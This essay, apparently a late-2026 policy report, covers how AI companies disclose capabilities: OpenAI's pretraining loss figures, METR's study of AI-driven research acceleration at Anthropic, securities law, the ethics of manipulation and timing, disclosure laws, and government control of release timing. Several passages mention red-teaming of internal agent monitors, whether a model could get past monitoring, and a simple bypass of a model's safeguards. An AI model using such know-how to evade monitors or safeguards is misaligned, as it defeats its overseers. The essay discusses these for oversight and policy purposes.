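In November 2026 the public got two kinds of evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI published its own measurements without letting outsiders verify them. Anthropic let outsiders study its internal data but stopped them from publishing most of what they thought important.

OpenAI's evidence was its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous collection of text. Researchers then test how well it predicts text it hasn't seen:

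**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)**

Lower scores are better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had started producing groundbreaking mathematics. By the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the third model about 47%. OpenAI expected further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70.

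Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the numbers gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Publishing the numbers anyway is some evidence that the company wanted more than publicity. It is weaker evidence that the numbers are correct, since false numbers would have revealed less to competitors.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published their own analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A company with a model at 0.76 would take five or six months to reach OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 at the newer rate, and about three years at the older one.

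Other people had the same numbers, so they could disagree. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a flaw in the measurement and that OpenAI admitted the test set was small. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens might also have distorted the comparison.

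The record also leaves out what models learn after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model could do much more. Teachers and nurses also can't learn from a score what to expect, because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Since the test text comes from OpenAI's private code, outsiders can analyse the scores but can't measure them again.

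OpenAI's disclosure put pressure on Anthropic. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, and on 4 December Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan said he was responding in kind, though he saw drawbacks in OpenAI's proposal to use loss to set limits on AI development.

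METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

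Outsiders would have struggled to detect the acceleration in AI progress on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same one.

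METR had agreed terms that made the redactions less harmful. It could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. So readers knew, for example, that METR had seen forecasts for future models, but not what the forecasts were. They still couldn't test METR's reasoning the way gw tested its analysis of OpenAI's data.

Outsiders could test the part that used public benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning models a year later. The redacted evidence might rule this out, but the public can't tell whether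 it does.

METR's access helped correct Anthropic's own account. In August the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from that version. "Less than two" was accurate but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

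Anthropic invited METR back knowing that it might be critical. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. The invitation is therefore some evidence that Anthropic wanted more than praise.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made one of its most important statements about future AI in the document it filed to sell shares. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI research that speeds up sharply, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed over 15 days:

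| 2026 | What the filing told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

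Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the last filing, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. That is sensible, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But a forecast is harder to check, and Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't name the future models or tell investors how big a speed-up to expect or by when.

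American securities law gives investors some reason to take such statements seriously. After the share sale, buyers can sue a company over an important false statement or omission in its filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over an honest opinion just because it turns out to be wrong, but they can if the company made the statement misleading by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion.

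Courts have also objected to companies that describe a risk as something that might happen when it already has. A federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company on those grounds in 2021. On 2 November, Anthropic changed its description of a failure from one that might happen to one that had happened. This rule encourages that kind of change, though Zinner doesn't say why the company made it.

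The law also discourages exaggeration. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. But securities law can discourage useful warnings too. When Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a planned share sale, it used a rule that allows a company to disclose only a few basic facts about the sale. Another rule lets a private company in this position keep publishing the factual information it regularly gives its customers, but doesn't cover forecasts. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to say nothing in public about what its next model will do.

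Filings also have a narrower purpose than public warnings. A company has to tell investors what would matter to someone buying its shares, so it might not have to mention a capability that endangered hospitals but was unlikely to affect its profits.

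## Is it right for a company to manage what the public expects?

A company can rightly try to change what people expect from AI by giving them facts and reasons it believes are good. It goes wrong when it picks facts, timing or wording so that people will misjudge what is coming. It can't avoid the issue by keeping quiet, because people who hear nothing still expect something, usually that next year's AI will be much like this year's.

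### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a company finds that its new model can do much of the work of insurance claims handlers. The company informs people if it publishes the finding and lets them draw their own conclusions. It persuades them if it gives reasons it thinks are sound for insurers to start retraining staff. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

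Trickery is the most relevant form of manipulation here, since company announcements nearly always come with reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills described a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Robert Noggle's version also covers attention. If you get people to concentrate on something that matters little to their decision, you can mislead them without saying anything false.

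By Mills's definition, an executive who sincerely believes a wild forecast isn't manipulating anyone. Michael Klenk's broader definition includes anyone who chooses a way to influence people without caring whether it shows them a good reason. A publicity team that posts whichever clip spreads fastest would count as manipulative, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. But frightening people isn't manipulative in itself. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may only make the danger feel as serious as it is.

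Companies could reply that they have to frame a result somehow. Even a surgeon who gives both an operation's 90% survival rate and its 10% death rate has to mention one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who can't help bumping into people but isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

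A good purpose doesn't fully excuse manipulation. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and many would allow manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But even if hospitals were ignoring accurate warnings about AI attacks, a company would have a moral reason to look for an honest way to make them act, such as phoning them, before exaggerating the danger.

### One test result, three ways

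Suppose the company in the insurance example gave its model 200 practice claims. The model handled 120 as well as an experienced person would, made minor mistakes on 60, and wrongly denied 20. Next month the legislature will vote on a bill that would require a person to review every denial.

**The company publishes everything.** Claims handlers can see which parts of their work the model does well, and legislators can see how often it refuses valid claims. There is little to object to, though the company still chose what to test. The company should put the 20 wrongful refusals in the summary, because few people will read the full report.

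**The company releases a selected demonstration.** A video shows the model settling six difficult claims perfectly. Every scene is genuine, but the company chose its best examples from a set of 200 claims, and the model matched an expert on 120 of them. If the company had picked six at random, the chance of six good results would have been only about 4%. Viewers who take the six as typical will think the model is much better than it is. A caption explaining how the examples were chosen and how the model did on all 200 claims would prevent this and make the video an ordinary advertisement.

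**The company waits until after the vote.** It has said nothing false, but it has kept legislators from learning something they need to know. The delay is innocent if the company was rechecking the scoring. If it waited so that legislators would reject the bill, the delay is manipulation on Massimo Renzo's account, which covers deliberate interference with people's efforts to respond to good reasons. If its lobbyists were calling the model reliable during the delay, the company was also deceiving legislators.

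Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is innocent or tactical, so the company would do well to set the publication date before running the test. That would also stop it from rushing out an alarming result the night before a vote, when nobody has time to check it.

### Could the company explain its choice openly?

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if you couldn't make the principle behind it public. John Rawls later required principles of justice to be ones that everybody could openly know and accept. Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), asked whether a liar could defend the lie to reasonable people, including those it was meant to deceive.

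A company can apply the idea by writing down its real reason for a choice of timing or wording and asking whether the plan would still work if everyone read that reason. A plan clearly fails this test if the reason is "We are waiting because legislators would pass the bill if they knew." The secrecy about the December cryptography findings is easier to defend, because "We are withholding the method because criminals would use it" passes.

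Passing Kant's publicity test doesn't make a decision right. Kant meant the test only to detect wrongs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, and a ruler with enough power could announce almost any policy and still carry it out. A company whose customers had no alternative could likewise admit that it published only flattering results and keep doing so.

Failing the test doesn't always make a decision wrong, either. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, and a company can't announce which flaw it is helping a browser maker repair. Whether a policy passes also depends on its wording. "We will hold this result until after Tuesday's vote" fails, but "We publish results when we think the time is right" passes, though a company could be following both.

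The philosopher David Luban suggested that when publicity would ruin a plan, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who ruined it would have good moral grounds for what they did. Legislators who changed their votes after learning about wrongful refusals would have such grounds because they would be doing their job, but gangsters who fled a raid would not. The test settles both of those cases, but it is less useful when a company delays bad news about jobs to prevent panic, because some people would react by panicking and others by sensibly changing careers.

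Some secrets are so sensitive that the people keeping them can't admit they exist. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a document, but the public can still debate when agencies should be allowed to do this. An AI company could similarly publish its rules for keeping secrets before it has any to keep.

Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, rejected Kant's approach. He thought it could be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. An AI executive might similarly decide that the public ignores honest warnings, so a little exaggeration would do more good. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement. Brad Hooker defended that requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010) against criticism from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter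 Singer. An AI company also has a practical reason not to exaggerate, because companies leak, and a single leaked memo about useful exaggeration would discredit its later warnings.

### Do AI companies have a duty to warn?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He said that most workers didn't know about the danger and that warning them was the first step.

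The case for a duty to warn the public is strong. A dam owner who learns that the dam may burst has to tell the people downstream, because they are in danger, they can't inspect the dam themselves, and warning them takes little effort. AI companies similarly know things about their models that office workers can't find out.

A company that warns the public about its AI systems could also stop building them. A writer at The Algorithmic Bridge answered Amodei's warning with "Then stop." Amodei's reply, in effect, is that stopping one company wouldn't stop the technology. He told Axios that you can't step in front of the train but can steer it a few degrees. Even if he is wrong about that, a company that refuses to stop still has a duty to warn the public, though the public doesn't owe it much thanks for doing so.

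Others thought the warning was alarmist or self-serving. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this, and had called for a transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Quartz later wrote that another of Amodei's warnings came from "a podium built out of venture capital".

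Huang also had an interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that would suffer if the public turned against AI. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. That is some evidence of sincerity, though the proposal would cost him little unless the tax were enacted.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, recounts:

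| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| May 2026 | Amodei | If AI does 90% of a job, people can do the other 10% and get about ten times as much done |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology |
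| July 2026 | Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics | AI has had no significant effect on the US labour market so far |

Unemployment in the United States was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory found that it had not risen more among people whose work Claude often automates than among other workers, although employers had become slower to hire young people for such jobs. His findings are evidence that the losses Amodei described have not come early, but the five years don't end until May 2030.

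Whether the warning was honest depends on whether Amodei believed it, had grounds for it, and was open about his uncertainty, not on whether it comes true. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet and explained why he expected it to. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so workers could move to similar jobs. AI is improving at finance, consulting and law all at once, which leaves a junior analyst with fewer similar jobs to move to. Economists can dispute this argument, which puts the warning closer to persuasion than to manipulation.

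Amodei's softer remarks of May 2026, made on stage with the head of JPMorgan Chase at a briefing on financial services, are harder to judge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, asked whether new evidence had changed his mind or whether alarming people had become politically damaging. At the same event, Amodei also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause big disruption, and he returned to the stronger warning a month later. Anthropic also let its own economist publish findings that did not fit well with Amodei's forecast, which a company trying to control expectations would have been tempted to prevent.

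### Should the company that causes the change set the terms?

Even an honest company may have too much influence over how others adapt. When Amodei warned about jobs, he also suggested what to measure, which data to use and how to tax the results. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions.

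Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024 and found similar rhetoric despite their different styles. Both presented AGI as the next stage of history and made their companies seem indispensable to it, without dwelling on the companies' commercial interests. They hardly mentioned futures in which someone else led the work or it went more slowly. Barkett worries that readers stop imagining such alternatives, and that the companies answer to no electorate for the future they describe.

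The usual answer is that somebody has to speak first, and only the company knows what its model can do. That is a good reason for the company to publish its test results but a weaker one for it to choose the remedy, since a claims handlers' union can read the 200 results and propose its own response. Barkett's evidence is also limited, since it covers two essays and doesn't measure how readers reacted. Americans' overall feeling about AI was still slightly negative two years later, which suggests that many were unconvinced.

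### Can forecasts make themselves come true?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. If enough customers believe a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that people's reactions will depend on what they believe about it as well as on what it does.

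Forecasts can also speed up a technology. Sociologists who study expectations argue that a promising forecast attracts money, skilled people and public support, which make it more likely to come true. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling regularly, and the chip industry later built its plans around that pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2028 could likewise persuade a company to spend now in case its rivals build it first.

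Job forecasts might work in a similar way. A manager who reads that AI will soon replace junior staff may stop hiring them before AI can do their work. Companies can also use forecasts as an excuse for job cuts. The Miami Herald reported that Deutsche Bank analysts expected "AI redundancy washing" in 2026, in which companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons.

But belief alone can't make a forecast come true. Moore's would have failed if engineers hadn't found ways to make components smaller. Some forecasts also prevent what they predict, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall in time. Amodei presumably hopes his warning will work like this, and it is more likely to if he tells people what would change the outcome. People who hear that "claims handling is finished" have only a reason to quit, but they have something to decide if they hear that "insurers will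 need half as many claims handlers by 2030 unless the law requires human review."

In his January essay, Amodei called the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable, and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He could reconcile these claims by saying that doom depends on many choices still to come, while the incentives to build AI are already overwhelming. But they are overwhelming partly because each company expects the others to continue, as chipmakers did under Moore's law. When the leader of a major AI company says that powerful AI is probably inevitable, he strengthens that expectation. How much is unknown, and the money at stake would probably keep the race going even if he said nothing.

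### Is it fair to tell some people first?

Staged disclosure gives some people an advantage over others. An investor who hears privately that a model can do most insurance claims work could sell shares in a claims-handling contractor to a buyer who doesn't know. A large bank with early access to an AI that finds software flaws becomes safer while its smaller competitors wait.

In some cases early notice protects the people who don't get it. When one of Project Glasswing's partners repairs a browser flaw, everyone who uses the browser benefits, and announcing the flaw publicly before the repair would have helped attackers. This justifies giving early notice to people who can repair something others rely on, for as long as the repair takes, but not to an investor, whose early knowledge protects nobody. The bank is a harder case, because early notice makes its customers safer but not those of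 its smaller rivals. An AI company could make early notice fairer by publishing how it chooses partners and when everyone else will get access.

Officials are supposed to act for everyone, so they have a better claim to early notice than investors do. But the AI Futures Project points out that company leaders with bad intentions would also want to brief the White House. A president who first heard about a secret AGI project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the company had already convinced him that it needed secrecy to keep China from getting the AI, he might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. A private briefing can therefore weaken oversight. The group wants chief executives to promise publicly that they won't build AGI in secret, and wants the public to be able to watch and criticise the people making the decisions.

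### Can preparing people replace asking them?

A surgeon can explain how to recover from an operation without asking whether you want it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) criticizes debates on AI safety for a similar omission. It argues that whether to build AGI at all comes logically before how to build it safely, and that people who want to build it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

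In its 2023 plans for AGI, OpenAI promised "public consultation for major decisions". But it wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, which ruled out one answer in advance. In his essay, Amodei similarly called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

If AGI is inevitable, a public vote against it would change little, and preparing people is more useful than asking whether they want it. Defenders of this view can add that societies rarely vote on new technologies. Nobody held a referendum on the car, for example, and people showed what they wanted by choosing whether to buy one.

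Customers' choices are a poor substitute for consent here, though, because a claims handler can refuse to use a chatbot and still lose her job to one. Even if no country can stop AI everywhere, each can decide how to use it within its borders, for example by requiring a person to review refused insurance claims. People can have a say in many such decisions without having a veto over AGI.

Consent may also have to continue after release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic consent includes the power to withdraw it, so people need a way to raise problems together once a system is in use. Gradual release could help, because each step gives them a chance to object, but it could also make objecting useless if the steps are hard to reverse. An insurer that has laid off its claims handlers, for example, can't easily return to the old system,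 even if the public decides it preferred dealing with people.

Honest disclosure matters for consent as well as for preparation. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent isn't valid if the doctor obtained it by manipulation. Likewise, public approval of the insurance model would be worth little if people had seen only the video of its six best results.

Preparation can't replace consent, because someone can be fully prepared for a system and still not want it. But people who oppose a system are also better off prepared, so a company that hasn't asked for the public's consent still has good reason to warn people. Asking for consent requires earlier disclosure than warning does. The insurance company could prepare claims handlers by publishing its results a year before it sold the model, but to seek consent from them, or from the legislators who represent them, it would have to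 publish while they could still refuse.

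## Who decides what is disclosed, and when?

AI companies still decide most of what is disclosed and when. California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosures, but mainly about catastrophic risks, and much of the information goes only to officials. In June 2026 the US government began to influence when companies released their strongest models, although no law required companies to get its permission.

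### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's very similar RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and comes with a code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance. The table draws on the laws themselves and on summaries by the AI Futures Project and by Charnock and colleagues.

| | California and New York | European Union |
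|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with the fullest duties for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | By default, those that took more than 10²⁵ |
| What the public gets | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on risks and tests by the time of each release | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a shortened risk report |
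| What only officials get | Quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold, a full model report, and reports of serious incidents |
| Models used only inside the company | The plan and the summaries cover them, but the release report doesn't | Unclear |

A company has 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity.

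The EU has the earliest trigger. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so notice can be due before training ends. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. One of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, says that the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Whether those duties cover a model that a company never sells is therefore open to dispute.

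None of these laws requires a company to tell the public about a capability before the company is ready to release the model. They are also of little use to people facing changes short of a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If the insurance company in the earlier example discovered that its model does most of a claims handler's work, it would not have to report this to anyone.

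### What should companies say about models they keep?

SB 53 and the European code don't specify what companies should disclose about internal models. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed questions in four categories.

| Category | Example of a question | Main benefit of answering | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for example at hacking? | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress | Rivals learn the company's plans and may race harder |
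| Usage | Do the models work unsteered for minutes, hours or days? | Outsiders can judge how bad an accident might be | Rivals copy new uses, and the company attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tried to get a model past its own monitoring? | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and what is forbidden? | Outsiders can check whether anyone restrains insiders | The company avoids investigating itself, or points to a rival with weaker rules |

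Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of the risks by publishing a summary and giving regulators or independent evaluators the details in confidence. For example, a company could tell the public that it uses AI to write training data, but tell only an evaluator where in the process it does so. It could also describe how it trains a model to behave well, since that reveals few weaknesses, but keep the design of its monitoring private.

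Outside scrutiny of that monitoring can be valuable. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Even a summary of some information could intensify the race between AI companies. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal models, outsiders would learn that AI was probably taking over more of its research, but rivals might shift their own computing in response. In such cases, Charnock and colleagues would give the figures only to regulators and evaluators.

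For companies that won't answer everything, the proposal prioritises four topics: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, what bad behaviour the company watches for, and how much human experts review changes to the training process. Only the first would help a hospital or bank prepare. The other three help people decide whether to trust the company.

A company could also give false or incomplete answers. Charnock and colleagues think it has little incentive to, because regulators can later use its published statements against it. That seems optimistic, given that Anthropic's misleading figure for its research speed-up came to light only because METR had seen a private version of the report.

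### When should the duty begin?

Claude Mythos shows how much the timing of disclosure can depend on the event that triggers it. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it voluntarily 42 days later. A rule requiring a report within 90 days of first internal use would have allowed Anthropic to wait until 25 May. A rule tied to general release would have allowed it to wait 105 days, until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class open to the public.

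**Disclosure on release** is convenient because companies already write system cards then. But they are also in the biggest hurry then. Another requirement pressures safety researchers to finish it quickly and badly, and takes them away from other work. The rule also misses models that stay inside the company. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came from a model it hadn't released, so this kind of rule would not have required any disclosure. The AI Futures Project worries that delaying releases widens the gap between internal and public models, and is unsure whether SB 53 and the EU Act do more good than harm.

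Companies haven't always published safety information when they release a model if doing so was voluntary. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

Companies could disclose a capability when they discover it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed", so that people have longer to prepare. Disclosure on discovery gives the longest lead time of any trigger that relies on test results, but a company can avoid discovering a capability by not testing for it. Mulani and Whittlestone raised this problem in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023). They suggested promising companies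 that officials would use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps giving companies some protection from lawsuits. Immediate publication could also expose flaws that nobody has repaired, so officials and defenders would sometimes have to be told before the public.

If companies disclosed a model when internal use began, outsiders would hear about it before employees started relying on it, which is when some of the most serious dangers begin. But this would move the rush to an earlier date. Companies also keep training models that staff already use, so it can be hard to say when internal use starts. They would also strongly resist describing products they hadn't announced.

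If companies report on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, a regulator can easily check whether a report has arrived, and nobody has to delay a release to write one. But a company could start using a much stronger model the day after a report and not mention it for three months. That delay is tolerable if progress is slow enough for the last report to be a reasonable guide to the next model, but it won't be one if AI sharply speeds up research.

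Charnock and colleagues combine two of these triggers. They would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. A change could count as significant if it invalidates the company's last written argument that its models are safe. The company would still judge that for itself, but some changes, such as Mythos Preview's large improvement over its predecessor at attacking browsers, would count by any reasonable definition.

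Mulani and Whittlestone would start even earlier. They proposed that companies voluntarily send the British government a report at least a month before training a powerful model, update it during training, and report again at least a month before release. The first report would mostly describe the computing power the company planned to use, which is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. They thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot, partly because a small team would be less likely to leak.

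### Opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project has proposed much broader disclosure as part of a possible agreement between the United States and China. Nearly everything an AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results, would be open to everyone. Companies would still protect customers' data and the models themselves.

A METR staff member who ran the organisation's first risk assessment across several companies welcomed this idea. For that assessment, METR had to show how each question related to the danger, and company lawyers and press officers then reviewed the answers. METR could ask about hazards it had already thought of but had little chance to find others. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once more experts could join in, they raised points the first group had missed.

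With open research, outsiders could look for problems without knowing in advance what to ask. Researchers at rival companies could check too, and they are well qualified to spot a broken rule and have every reason to report it. But companies would give up some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR staff member expects that the world will probably have to settle for outside audits. That opinion deserves some weight, because METR does such audits and would be less important if everyone could see the research.

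### How Washington came to control timing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed agencies to develop a classified test for identifying "covered frontier models", which have advanced hacking abilities, and to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before trusted partners got it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the scheme had to protect companies' confidential information. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The accounting firm EY reports that several developers had already agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government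 testing body, early access to their models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, as DW reported. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* described it as apparently the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate users by nationality.

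The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a program and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

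Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known something it didn't share. Either way, the order was a poor warning because it showed the public that officials were alarmed but gave hospitals and banks no information they could act on. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

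OpenAI had meanwhile been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to release the model in stages but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. On 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said, more mildly, that it had started small at the government's request and "shared" its partners' participation with officials. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

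Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told employees that limiting the release at the government's request was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people defending against cyberattacks. The company had accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. A year earlier, it had said it might give a risky model only to trusted users, so its complaint was mainly about the government's role in choosing them.

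CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

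The official had a point legally, because the executive order created no licence. But two weeks before the preview, the government had effectively forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI could reasonably have feared the consequences of refusing. The delay gave the public some notice of GPT-5.6's abilities, though too little for most hospitals to act on.

### A framework that the public can't read

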